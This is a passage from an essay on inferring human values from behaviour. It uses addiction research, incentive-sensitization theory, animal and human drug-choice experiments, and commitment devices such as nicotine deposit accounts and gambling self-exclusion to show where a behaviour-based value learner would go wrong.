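Suppose a lonely woman scrolls through a social media feed on 80 percent of the evenings when she could call a friend instead. Under noisy rationality with β = 1, she values scrolling more than calling by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. She then learns that most of the friendly replies she gets come from automated accounts, and she scrolls on only 30 percent of such evenings. The difference is now ln(0.3 / 0.7), or about −0.85. The feed itself has not changed, so the drop of about 2.2 suggests that she valued it largely for the company she thought it gave her.

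Diet soda would probably give a different result. If a man chose a sweet drink over water 90 percent of the time, and still did so 88 percent of the time after learning that it had no calories, his preference would have fallen only from about 2.2 to 2.0. In de Font-Reaulx's terms, the information removes whatever value the drink had through its expected effect on nourishment, and nearly all of the original value remains. This result does not show whether he wants the sweetness or the pleasure, since the drink still provides both. To find out, the learner could offer him something he enjoys equally that isn't sweet.

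Millikan could reply that the test shows what people believe about a drink, not what the craving is for. The man may never have thought that sweetness meant nourishment, because his craving came from natural selection and didn't depend on that belief. On her account, his choices after hearing the facts can't change what the craving evolved to do. This reply protects the theory from the test but makes it a poor guide for an assistant, which would be serving an aim that the man doesn't recognize and that has no effect on his informed choices.

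The learner can infer more when people change their behavior after such news than when they don't. If the woman stops scrolling, that is fairly good evidence that she wanted company. If she continues, she may have wanted entertainment, or she may have wanted company and kept scrolling out of habit. The learner could also check whether she says she feels cheated, whether she chooses a call over the feed when she plans her evening in the morning, and whether she stops opening the feed in weeks when she sees her friends. The last sign is especially useful because it doesn't depend on how the learner words a question. If an evening with friends makes her lose interest in the feed, but an equally enjoyable film watched alone does not, a desire for company better explains her scrolling than a desire for pleasure in general.

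## Whether compulsive behavior tracks pleasure

Smoking is evidence for hedonism only if the person smokes for pleasure. Foddy and Savulescu think that addicts take drugs for pleasure. For much of the twentieth century, the usual scientific view was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. In 1993 the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed instead that severe addiction develops because drugs strengthen the urge to take them without becoming any more enjoyable. This is called incentive-sensitization theory.

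### Wanting and liking

Incentive-sensitization theory separates liking, the pleasure a thing gives, from wanting, the motivational pull toward it. Wanting in this sense is not a considered preference, since the sight of a lighter can trigger it in a smoker who sincerely hopes to quit.

*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) explains how addiction can make people want a drug more without liking it more. Dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produces wanting but not liking. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to cues associated with it. This change, called sensitization, can last for years after the person stops using the drug. Cues therefore trigger stronger wanting over time, whether or not the person still enjoys the drug as much.

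People can resist these urges, unlike the cues in Bernheim and Rangel's theory, which override choice completely. But a former user may have to resist many times, and one failure can start a binge.

### Rats that like sugar but will not eat it

Berridge originally assumed, like most neuroscientists in the 1980s, that dopamine produced pleasure. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts how experiments on rats changed his mind. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, so researchers can judge from a rat's face whether it likes a taste.

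Researchers destroyed 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine in two reward-related regions of rats' brains. The rats no longer ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But when researchers put a sweet solution into the rats' mouths, the rats showed the normal signs of liking it. After training to dislike the same taste, they began to gape at it, so their reactions were not just fixed reflexes. A value learner given data only on what these rats pursued would infer that sugar had no value to them.

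Raising dopamine makes rats run more eagerly toward sweet food, eat more and work harder to get it, but *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that changing dopamine does not reliably change how much they seem to like it. A value learner observing the extra effort could wrongly infer that the food had become more pleasant.

In a more extreme experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, researchers stimulated part of rats' amygdalas whenever the rats encountered an electrified rod. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks remained unpleasant. Robinson and Berridge think people with addictions may want something they don't like at all, but only in a few extreme cases.

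*Putting desire on a budget* emphasizes dopamine's effect on effort rather than on how desirable rewards are. When food is free, changing an animal's dopamine level does not change which food it prefers, but when the preferred food takes work, more dopamine makes the animal work harder for it. On this account, a learner would mistake lower sensitivity to effort for stronger desire. On either account, how hard an animal works is a poor measure of its pleasure.

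### Doses too low to feel

In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low intravenous dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They reported no pleasure or arousal from the dose, and it had no detectable effect on the heart or circulation. They said that both buttons delivered only salt water, and often insisted that they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they believed was a placebo, but did not work for an actual placebo.

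A learner would infer that these people valued the drug more than the placebo. It would be wrong to infer that they chose the drug for pleasure, since they reported none and did not expect any. A hedonist could suggest that the drug gave them a pleasure too faint to notice, but that seems hard to test. The experiments show that people can pursue a drug without noticeable pleasure, but not how often this happens at ordinary doses.

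### Gambling that starts with a prescription

Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine. Unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioral addictions, but they give normal ratings to the taste of sugar and milkshakes. Doctors often prescribe drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45 percent of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, which can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. That figure includes people whose urges never become an addiction.

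This is good evidence that changing dopamine activity can cause compulsive behavior. The evidence that it does so without increasing pleasure is narrower, and comes from patients who crave and take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, another Parkinson's medication. These patients rated the medication rather than gambling. The more dopamine it released in their brains, the more they reported wanting it compulsively, but dopamine release was not correlated with how much they liked it.

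Suppose a woman who has never gambled starts visiting a casino every week after her doctor changes her prescription. A learner with access only to her bank statements would infer that she now values gambling. If it also had her prescription history, it should consider that the drug may have made her want to gamble, and it could suggest that she talk to her doctor before it books another trip.

Slot machines may also increase wanting in people who take no medication. Rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts a reward half the time than to one that predicts it every time. If people respond similarly, a learner that treated attraction as a measure of pleasure could conclude that uncertain payouts made a machine more enjoyable.

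### Whether addicts stop enjoying the drug

The philosopher Hanna Pickard has criticized the theory on the grounds that drug liking often does not decline in addiction. Robinson and Berridge agree that there is little evidence of a general decline, and accept some blame for the misunderstanding because a diagram in their 1993 paper showed liking going down. Their theory requires only that wanting grow out of proportion to liking. A ten-year study of drinkers found this pattern in those who developed an alcohol use disorder. They reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it remained high and stable.

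It would therefore be wrong to tell a learner that addicts in general pursue what they no longer enjoy. Pleasure may still be part of why these drinkers drink, but it poorly explains why their wanting increased. If a man used to drink on 50 percent of evenings and now drinks on 90 percent, then under noisy rationality with β = 1, the learner's estimate of the value of drinking over not drinking rises from 0 to 2.20. As long as he enjoys each drink as much as before, the learner should look for a cause other than pleasure.

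A hedonist could reply that the man has come to care more about pleasure. But then he should also pursue his other pleasures more than he used to, whereas sensitized wanting is usually limited to particular rewards. When researchers paired amygdala stimulation with either sugar or cocaine, rats pursued the paired reward and ignored the other. If the man has lost interest in good food and films while drinking more, a stronger pull toward alcohol explains his behavior better than a greater love of pleasure.

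### Relief and other purposes

Pickard (2024), in *Craving for drugs*, accepts that incentive sensitization explains some cravings, but argues that many others have a purpose the person would recognize. People use drugs to relieve pain, stress or boredom, to stay awake, to feel safe or to get on with others, as well as for pleasure. In a study she cites of people addicted to both cocaine and heroin, cocaine use was linked to good moods and good news, and heroin use to sadness, anger and bad news. A learner that explained both habits by a single desire for pleasure would have trouble predicting which drug a person would take on a given day.

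Patients who become dependent on opioids in the hospital provide further evidence that drug seeking is purposeful. Some go home, enter withdrawal and think they have the flu. They feel terrible but do not crave opioids, because they don't know that an opioid would help. Withdrawal therefore does not produce a craving for the drug until people learn that the drug relieves it.

Drug use for relief complicates the case against hedonism, because psychological hedonism says people are motivated to avoid pain as well as to seek pleasure. Someone who takes heroin to escape misery fits that theory fairly well. But a learner that recorded this person's motive as "pleasure" would choose the wrong kind of help. It might offer a vacation or a better television when the person needed methadone for withdrawal or treatment for depression.

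Robinson and Berridge doubt that relief is the main cause of compulsive addiction. Cocaine withdrawal can be fairly mild and short, and many people relapse months after detoxification. These are strong objections to the idea that people use drugs mainly to avoid withdrawal, but weaker ones to Pickard's broader account, because detoxification does not cure loneliness, poverty or grief.

Pickard also describes cravings that come from attachment. Some people think of a drug as an old friend or a lover, and some build their identity around using it. In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (Pickard, 2026), she argues that this identity can be a source of value, so giving up the drug means losing a sense of who one is. She recounts psychologist Robert West's informal study of long-term smokers who had quit that week. Half called themselves ex-smokers, and half of those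 were still not smoking six months later, while everyone who had called themselves a smoker had started again.

The study does not show that identity caused the difference, since people who were finding it easier to quit may have been more willing to call themselves ex-smokers. But if Pickard is right, some drug use expresses a person's sense of who they are, and a substitute that felt just as good might not satisfy them. A value learner would need further evidence before attributing such use to pleasure or relief alone.

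### When rats can choose something else

In early experiments, rats with unlimited access to cocaine kept pressing a lever for it and neglected food and water, and 90 percent of them died within three weeks. A learner that watched them might conclude that they valued cocaine above everything else, though Pickard points out that they lived alone in bare cages.

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward*, Lenoir, Serre and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between an intravenous dose of cocaine and 20 seconds' access to water sweetened with saccharin. Each day, the rats sampled both options and then made eight choices. Ninety-four percent of them preferred the saccharin, and they continued to prefer it when the researchers increased the cocaine dose sixfold. None of another 11 rats preferred cocaine, even though they had previously had access to it for six hours a day over three weeks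 and their daily intake had more than tripled.

The rats still chose cocaine about 16 percent of the time. With β at 1, a learner would estimate that saccharin was worth about 1.7 more to them than cocaine. When only the cocaine lever delivered anything, rats learned to prefer it. A learner that saw only those rats could infer that cocaine was better than nothing, but not how it compared with anything else. Rats chose cocaine over plain water, so thirst does not explain the preference for saccharin. *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* likewise reports a preference for sweet water in rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty.

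Timing may explain part of the result. Sweet water is rewarding within seconds, while the effect of cocaine takes longer to peak. Lenoir and colleagues delayed the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and the rats still preferred it. But Pickard cites later work in which delaying both rewards by about 40 seconds on average shifted rats' choices toward the drug. A value learner that ignored timing could infer that the rats preferred sweetness when they were choosing the faster reward.

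The saccharin result does not count against hedonism either, because rats may enjoy sweetness more than cocaine. Marco Venniro and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA) tested a different reward. Their rats could press one lever for a drug or another to open a door and spend time with another rat. NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019) reports that the rats opened the door more than 90 percent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine.

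The researchers then compared rats that had given up methamphetamine for company with rats that had lost access to it. They measured craving by how often the rats pressed the drug lever in a 30-minute test. Among the rats that had lost access, presses rose from about 25 on day 1 to 38 on day 15 in females, and from about 15 to 35 in males. Among the rats that had chosen company, presses stayed at about 20 in both sexes. A learner that recorded only how long each rat had gone without the drug would miss this difference.

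The original paper, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018), found that rats preferred company across different drugs, doses and training conditions, though delay and punishment weakened the preference. *What does a dollar mean to you?* describes a 2021 study in which rats always chose company over cocaine unless the company came late or with a punishment. Alcohol can produce the opposite result, as the title of *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* indicates. A learner should therefore not assume that rats will choose company over every drug. These experiments also don't show why rats want company, which they may find pleasant too.

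### Paying people not to take drugs

Experiments with people have mostly used money as the alternative to the drug. In *Alternative reinforcers differentially modify cocaine self-administration by humans* (Hart, 2000), six experienced cocaine smokers chose between a dose of cocaine and a $5 voucher. They chose cocaine more often as the dose increased, and less often when the voucher was for money rather than merchandise.

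Kirkpatrick, Gunderson and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of intranasal methamphetamine and d-amphetamine self-administration by humans*, varied the amount of money offered as an alternative to the drug. Thirteen men who used methamphetamine first sampled a dose of methamphetamine, d-amphetamine or a placebo. The next day they chose ten times between working for a tenth of the dose and working for a tenth of the money. The seven men who could earn up to $5 in a session chose the drug 41 percent of the time, while the six who could earn up to $20 chose it 17 percent of the time.

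With β at 1, those choices imply that the drug was worth about 0.4 less than the $5 option and 1.6 less than the $20 option. The two groups did not differ in their ratings of the drugs' effects, so a difference in pleasure is unlikely to explain the gap. On a scale from −4 to 4, the men gave the larger methamphetamine dose an average liking score of 2.8. Most of them still took the money, though a hedonist could say they planned to buy something they would enjoy more. Only three of the 13 were dependent on methamphetamine, so the result is weak evidence about severe addiction.

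Treatment programs use the same principle when they offer people vouchers, prizes or jobs on condition that they abstain. Pickard calls this treatment highly effective. She suggests that a job may be worth more to the person than the drug, while a small prize may work by making them think about what they want in the longer term. A learner would have to distinguish these explanations, because in the first case the person may have been using drugs for lack of anything better, while in the second they may already have preferred to abstain.

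These results rule out the idea that addicts always take the drug whatever else is available, but they don't rule out incentive sensitization. Robinson and Berridge say that a sensitized person can respond to incentives and often resist the urge. They compare the urge to a starving person's hunger, which distorts choices without removing the ability to choose.

### How many people stop

Pickard, citing a 2023 report from a US government health agency, says that most people who have met the criteria for a substance use disorder eventually consider themselves recovered. That claim does not distinguish treated from untreated people. Robinson and Berridge say that many people who abuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties, but give no figure. They also cite an estimate that only 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin become addicted.

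A learner that observed someone only at 22 could easily mistake a temporary period of heavy drug use for a lasting preference. If it learned mainly from the records of treatment clinics, it would also miss the people who stopped without help. But recovery doesn't show why these people used drugs. They may have found better alternatives, needed less relief or enjoyed the drug less as they got older.

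Robinson and Berridge suggest that many people who stop on their own never became strongly sensitized. That is plausible, but the theory would be untestable if failure to quit were the only sign of sensitization. Brain imaging offers a separate measure, and some studies have found that people whose reward systems react more strongly to drug cues are more likely to relapse.

### Separating pleasure, relief and pull

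Researchers could find out which of these motives matters most to a particular smoker by removing them one at a time. Suppose the smoker usually has a cigarette on 90 percent of occasions. The researchers could relieve withdrawal with a nicotine patch, hide the packs and lighters that trigger wanting, or supply a bland cigarette with the usual amount of nicotine. With invented smoking rates and β at 1, the results might look like this:

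| What the researchers change | What this mainly removes | Smoking rate | Fall in the estimated value of smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 90% | 0 |
| The smoker wears a patch | Relief | 69% | 1.40 |
| No packs or lighters are in sight | Pull | 85% | 0.46 |
| The cigarette is bland | Pleasure | 87% | 0.30 |

This person smokes mainly for relief, and pleasure accounts for only about 0.30 of the original 2.20.

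Real results would be harder to interpret because these motives affect one another. Robinson and Berridge note that withdrawal can make cues more powerful, so a nicotine patch may weaken the pull of cues as well as relieve withdrawal. The researchers would need to test combinations, such as a patch with and without cigarettes in sight, and check that the bland cigarette was less enjoyable but no worse at relieving withdrawal.

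Before each choice, researchers should ask the smoker how bad they feel, how strong the urge is and how much they expect to enjoy the cigarette, and afterward how much they did enjoy it. Expected enjoyment matters because a smoker who keeps expecting to enjoy cigarettes and keeps being disappointed is still seeking pleasure. If a smoker feels fine, expects no enjoyment and still lights up whenever they see a pack, an urge triggered by the pack is a better explanation than a search for pleasure or relief. Habit is another possibility. Pickard describes an experiment in which people used to eating popcorn at the movies ate stale popcorn almost as readily as fresh, as long as they used their usual hand. Asking the smoker to use the other hand would be an easy way to check for habit.

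The learner could then choose more suitable help, such as patches if the person smokes for relief, a more enjoyable alternative if they smoke for pleasure, or a house without cigarettes if they smoke because of pull. But the experiment can't settle whether the learner should treat pull as something the person wants. Pickard describes cue-induced craving as a desire for the drug for its own sake. A designer who thinks every desire counts might therefore have the learner supply the cigarettes, even though the smoker doesn't expect to enjoy them.

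## What commitment devices and self-exclusion show

People sometimes restrict their own future choices. Smokers have put up deposits that they lose if they fail a nicotine test, and gamblers have asked every licensed betting site in their country to refuse their bets. Becker and Murphy's rational smoker would never do this, because a person with consistent preferences can leave an unwanted option alone. A learner that sees someone restrict their own choices therefore has evidence of conflicting preferences, which the smoking or gambling alone could not provide.

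### What a shorter menu is worth

Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain the demand for one with a person who chooses a menu in the morning and a meal from it at lunchtime. Each meal has two values. Its commitment value, u, is what it is worth to her when nothing else is on the menu. Its temptation value, v, measures how strongly she craves it at lunchtime. The menu as a whole is worth

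max(u + v) − max(v)

She eats whichever meal has the highest u + v. The strongest temptation on the menu lowers its value whether or not she gives in. Suppose u is 5 for a salad and 1 for a burger, while v is 0 for the salad and 3 for the burger:

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Salad and burger | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Burger only | 4 | 3 | 1 |

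With both on the menu she eats the salad, but resisting the burger lowers the value of the meal to her by 3. She would therefore give up anything worth less than 3 to eat somewhere that serves only salad. A woman with the same u and no cravings would value the longer menu at 5, the same as salad alone, so she would give up nothing to have the burger removed. Both women eat salad every day, so a learner that recorded only their lunches could not tell them apart.

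If the burger's temptation value were 5, the first woman would eat the burger, and the longer menu would be worth only 1. Her lunches would suggest that she prefers burgers, but her choice of restaurant would still show that she would rather eat salad. In principle, a learner could use her choices between menus to separate the two rankings that her lunch choices combine.

A value learner can treat a person's choice to limit her own options as evidence of temptation only if it assumes she has no other reason for the choice. A woman may choose a vegetarian restaurant because her friends eat there, and a man may lock up his savings to keep them from his relatives. Experiments are most useful when such reasons are unlikely.

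### Smokers who stake their own money

A bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao offered smokers a savings account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Those who opened one then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports on a study of 2,000 smokers. The bank offered the account to 781 of them, chosen at random.

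Eighty-three of the smokers who received the offer, or 11 percent, signed up. They staked an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly what they would have spent on cigarettes in six months. Two-thirds failed the test and lost their money. Even so, the offer helped some people quit. In a surprise test at 12 months, when nobody had money at stake, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group. Between 9 and 15 percent of the control group had quit, depending on how the researchers counted people they couldn't test.

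The signers seemed more interested in quitting than the people who declined. Seventy-four percent of them had said they would stop within six months, compared with 48 percent of the others, and 66 percent tried to avoid places that made them want to smoke, compared with 51 percent. But something besides the penalty also attracted people. Twelve percent signed up when a bank employee came by each week to collect deposits, compared with only 4 percent when smokers had to go to the branch themselves. Some may have wanted the convenience or the mild pressure of a weekly visit.

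### Drinkers who accept less money to stay sober

Schilbach (2019) set a harder test in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, in which some people could commit only by accepting a smaller payment. For three weeks, 229 male cycle rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, visited an office every evening and took a breathalyzer test. Some could choose how Schilbach would pay them for the following week. One option paid 120 rupees for arriving sober and 60 for arriving with any alcohol in their blood. The other paid a fixed 90, 120 or 150 rupees regardless of the result.

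A man who chose the sobriety payment over a fixed 90 rupees might simply have expected to arrive sober most days and so to earn more. But the sobriety payment could never exceed 120 rupees, and about half the men still chose it over a fixed 120. About a third chose it over a fixed 150 rupees, which meant giving up at least 30 rupees a day, about a tenth of a typical day's earnings.

These choices are hard to reconcile with the theory that the men drank exactly as much as they wanted to, but what they wanted instead is much less clear. The sobriety payments raised the share who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, but total drinking hardly changed, because the men mostly drank later in the evening. A learner that inferred that the men wanted to give up alcohol would have inferred more than the evidence supports. They may have wanted to get through the working day sober, or to go home with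 more of their wages. Those who received the sobriety payments saved over 50 percent more at the office than men who received similar sums unconditionally.

### People who limit their own phones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also set daily limits on apps such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. Limits were optional, but 89 percent of the group used the feature and 78 percent still had binding limits in the final weeks. Social media use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

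The limits understate the problem if scrolling is habit-forming, because using less today makes people want less tomorrow. To measure this, the researchers paid another random group $2.50 for every hour they cut. Use fell by 39 percent while the payments lasted, and in the fourth through sixth weeks after they ended it was still 12 minutes a day below the control group's. Allcott and colleagues put both effects into a model and estimated that without self-control problems, people would use social media 31 percent less, a drop of 48 minutes a day.

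The remaining 69 percent matters just as much to a learner. In a June 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that overuse costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or $20.3 billion a year across American users. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms give Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. So most users want to scroll less than they do, but still far more than not at all. Deleting the apps would usually be a worse mistake for an assistant than leaving them alone.

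A learner also shouldn't subtract 31 percent from everyone's use, because the effect varied widely. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22 percent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. The average may also be out of date, since the experiment took place early in the pandemic and before short videos filled most feeds. The researchers also guided people through setting limits that matched the use they said they wanted. Far fewer people would probably have found and used the feature on their own.

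### Gamblers who exclude themselves

People also seek commitment devices outside experiments. In Britain, Gamstop lets people bar themselves from online gambling for between six months and five years. Gamstop (2026) counted 614,738 people with a current exclusion in July 2026, more than half of them for the full five years. Registrations in the first half of the year were 16 percent higher than a year earlier, with a record 12,236 in May. People who choose five years can have the exclusion renew automatically, and by the end of 2025 more than half did, according to SBC News' *Gamstop data suggests youth more conscious about gambling* (2026).

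Australia's register, BetStop, covers online and telephone betting. The country's communications regulator, ACMA, reports in *BetStop* (2026) that 65,430 people signed up between the register's opening in August 2023 and 30 June 2026. Of these, 25,155, or 38 percent, chose to exclude themselves for life.

Registration is free but can be a large sacrifice, because someone who enjoys an occasional bet gives that up along with the binges. A person who signs up for five years or for life must expect avoiding the binges to matter more. A learner given only data on how much these people had gambled would have ranked many of them among the keenest gamblers in the country.

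Registering does not guarantee that a person stops gambling. Of the Australians who registered, 25,270 no longer have an active exclusion, and ACMA counts those who completed theirs together with those who canceled early. Excluded gamblers can also use betting shops, which neither register covers, or unlicensed sites. The people with most reason to register are those who expect to be tempted, so a value learner should allow for some of them to gamble during an exclusion even if they sincerely want to stop. A learner that took behavior as a reliable guide to values would instead treat this gambling as proof that they had wanted to gamble all along.

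### Paying to lose a craving

A person can also keep the option and pay for a drug that makes it less tempting. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, the drug lowers v, the option's temptation value. If the drug cut the burger's v from 3 to 1, the menu with both meals would be worth 4 instead of 2, so the diner would pay up to 2 for the drug.

A learner should be more careful with these purchases than with a deposit contract, because people with no inner conflict buy the same drugs. A rational smoker might buy nicotine patches to quit or to get through a long flight. Someone who takes semaglutide, which reduces appetite, may want to control diabetes or lose weight and regard the lost pleasure in food as a drawback. It would help to know whether they would choose semaglutide over a drug that caused the same weight loss without reducing their appetite.

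Disulfiram, an old treatment for alcoholism, is closer to a true commitment device because it makes people feel ill if they drink. A man who was content with his drinking would have no reason to take it unless a court or his wife insisted.

People who don't buy such drugs also aren't necessarily happy to smoke. Giné and colleagues cite a 2001 survey in which only 17 percent of American smokers had used a nicotine replacement in the past year. Some of the rest may have been happy to smoke, but others may have disliked the price or the side effects, or doubted that it would work.

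### Why so few people commit

If most smokers want to quit, it seems odd that only 11 percent signed a contract that would have helped them. People also tend to turn down commitment when it costs money. In an experiment on tedious work, cited by Schilbach, 59 percent of students chose to restrict themselves when it was free, but only 9 percent did when it cost 25 cents. Someone who believes that choices reveal preferences could take these low rates as a sign that people are mostly content with how they behave.

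Laibson (2015) argues in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that people with a serious present bias often have good reason not to commit. Suppose a person has an hour's paperwork to do. The effort costs them between $0 and $40, depending on how busy the day is, and each day of delay costs $5. They count everything after today at 0.7 of its value. Without a commitment, they wait for a day when the effort costs less than about $14.70, and effort and delay together cost them about $16 on average. Committing to do it on the first day would cost $20 on average, because that day might be a busy one.

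Without present bias, the same person would get the job done for about $15. Procrastination costs them about $1, and a binding promise would cost them another $4. People who underestimate their bias see even less reason to commit, and Laibson calculates that a $5 fee for setting up the contract would remove most of the remaining demand. Smoking does far more damage than late paperwork, but smokers also value flexibility, and many expect to quit without help.

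A refusal to commit is therefore weak evidence that someone is content. A household assistant might learn more from smaller commitments, which are common. Laibson (2018) lists web-blocking software, deleting a distracting app and, with a question mark, buying a pint of ice cream instead of a gallon. The last example is uncertain because some people only want a pint. The smart pantry's owner made this kind of commitment by keeping only a few small bags of Doritos in the house, and the pantry undid it.

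### Buyers who are confused or overconfident

A more damaging objection is that many people who accept commitments don't understand what they are agreeing to. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that offered contracts to 1,248 gym members. Many agreed to a penalty for going too rarely, but some of them also accepted contracts that penalized them for going too often. It is hard to see what single problem both contracts would solve. Take-up had little to do with how present-biased people were, or thought they were, and demand fell when the researchers gave people information that made them more aware of the bias.

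Noisy rationality predicts some of this. With β at 1, a person who values signing a contract at 1 unit less than not signing will still sign about 27 percent of the time, more than twice the rate at which smokers on Mindanao signed. Of the 83 smokers who signed, about 12 had just told the bank's marketer that they did not want to stop smoking at any time in their lives. They may have changed their minds during the conversation, or found the marketer hard to refuse.

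Random error is a poor explanation for the choices of the drinkers in Chennai. Each man chose three times between the sobriety payment and a fixed amount, which differed each time. Someone choosing at random would contradict himself half the time, for example by taking a fixed 90 rupees but turning down a fixed 150. Fewer than 7 percent of the men contradicted themselves in any given week. The share choosing sobriety payments also rose slightly over the three weeks, when it should have fallen if confused men were learning from the money they lost. Schilbach can't rule out that some men wanted to look good in front of the staff.

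Allcott and colleagues make a similar case for their phone limits. Participants set and kept the limits over 12 weeks, whereas the gym members made a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who used the limits more also tended to report more addictive behavior and a stronger wish to cut down. That kind of link was largely missing among the gym members.

People can understand a commitment and still choose one that is too weak. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) studied 913 people in the Philippines and offered half of them an account that committed them to regular deposits. Those who opened one chose their own penalty for missing a payment. Twenty-seven percent of those offered the account opened one, and 55 percent of these defaulted and paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. More than half of the defaults came right after the opening deposit, so most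 defaulters paid the penalty without having saved much.

John's explanation is that people who only partly foresee their own weakness choose penalties too small to stop them. Those who foresee it better tended either to decline the contract or to choose larger penalties and keep up their payments. If this is right, a failed commitment shows that the person misjudged the temptation, not that they never wanted to save. It also means a learner shouldn't offer contracts freely just to find out what people want, since the people most likely to accept a weak one are also likely to lose money on it.

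### Why the earlier self should win

Suppose the diner fully understands her choice and picks the restaurant with no burgers, but at lunchtime she would have liked one. Bernheim and Rangel argued that patterns of choice cannot settle which of two conflicting choices should count. A commitment is also a choice made at a particular time, so it cannot settle the question either.

Economists have modeled the conflict in two ways. In the older approach, which Robert Strotz introduced in 1955, the woman's preferences change between morning and lunchtime, and her morning self limits what her later self can choose. Removing the burger then helps one self and harms the other, so we can't say that she is better off overall. Gul and Pesendorfer instead give her a single set of preferences that includes a dislike of being tempted, so in their model she is better off without the burger.

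Behavior can't show that the second model is correct, though it would be convenient for a learner if it were. Gul and Pesendorfer point out that the two models predict the same choices when a person always gives in to temptation. In *Dynamic Inconsistency and Self-Control*, Bénabou and Pycia show that even the formula with self-control can describe a taxing struggle between a "Planner" and a "Doer" within a person. The learner would still need a reason to favor the Planner or the Doer, as it would with the dieter's two systems in Peysakhovich's model.

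Those who follow Frankfurt would favor the morning choice if she endorses it on reflection, but people also commit themselves while upset or ashamed. Gamstop's registrations fell while England were playing in the 2026 World Cup and rose afterward, especially on the next working day. Gamstop suggests that people were reflecting on their gambling. They may also have just lost money, which could sway a five-year decision. Similarly, the man who thinks his sexual desires are the devil's work might pay a good deal, out of shame, for software that blocks certain websites.

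The best answer comes from people who have lived under the restriction. In Chennai, Schilbach put one group of men on the sobriety payments for about two weeks without giving them a choice. When he then let everyone choose, these men were about 14 percentage points more likely than the control group to give up money for further sobriety payments, although the estimate is imprecise. Similarly, a gambler who renews an exclusion after five years has lived both with and without it, and their later self agrees with the earlier one's choice.

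A learner can also take both selves' wishes into account by adding a delay. Most British banks let customers block gambling payments on their cards, and many keep a canceled block in place for a while, typically 48 or 72 hours. An assistant could likewise stop ordering cigarettes when its owner asks it to, and start again only if the owner still wants them two days after changing their mind. This works if the craving fades before the delay ends. If the owner still wants cigarettes after two calm days, the assistant has good reason to think the earlier request no longer reflects what they want.

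### How much weight a learner could give this evidence

Among the smokers on Mindanao, about 18 percent of those who said they wanted to stop right away signed the contract when the bank offered it, compared with about 6 percent of those who said they never wanted to stop. If a learner starts out thinking that a smoker is equally likely to be in either group, a signature raises the probability that the smoker wants to quit to about 75 percent, while a refusal lowers it only to about 47 percent.

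With the values given earlier for a learner that considers several models, hiding the cigarettes is the best choice only if that probability is above five in six. A single signature is therefore not enough, and the learner should keep buying the usual pack along with some patches. A second sign that is independent and equally informative, such as the smoker starting to avoid a bar where everyone smokes, would raise the probability to 90 percent and make hiding the cigarettes the best choice.

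These rates depend on the smokers accurately reporting what they want, and the 6 percent comes from about 12 people, so the exact figures matter less than the imbalance between signing and refusing. The learner could get better estimates by measuring how often a particular person agrees to things at random. If a smoker would also sign a contract that penalized smoking too little, their signature on the first contract is almost no evidence of what they want.

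Commitments are much weaker evidence against hedonism, though they do count against the crude version, in which people want whatever pleasure is most immediate. A smoker who stakes $11 on quitting may be hoping for a longer and more pleasant life, and the diner may avoid burgers because resisting them is unpleasant. Stronger evidence would be people giving up a pleasure and getting something other than pleasure in return. The phone experiment offers a hint of this, since people who cut their use reported better concentration, most clearly when the researchers were paying them, but no clear gain in happiness. A few weeks may be too short for happiness to change, so a learner should lower its weight on pleasure only slightly.

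## What systems trained on user behavior have learned

Social media apps choose which posts to show by learning from how people react to them, and some companies train chat assistants partly on users' ratings of their answers. These deployed systems are the closest existing test of what happens when a learner treats behavior as reliable evidence of what people value.

Feed rankers aren't value learners, because they predict what users will do rather than infer a reward function from it. A typical ranker predicts how likely a user is to click on, share or reply to each post, multiplies each prediction by a weight set by the company, and puts the posts with the highest totals first. In April 2023 Twitter's ranker predicted ten kinds of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on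 Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

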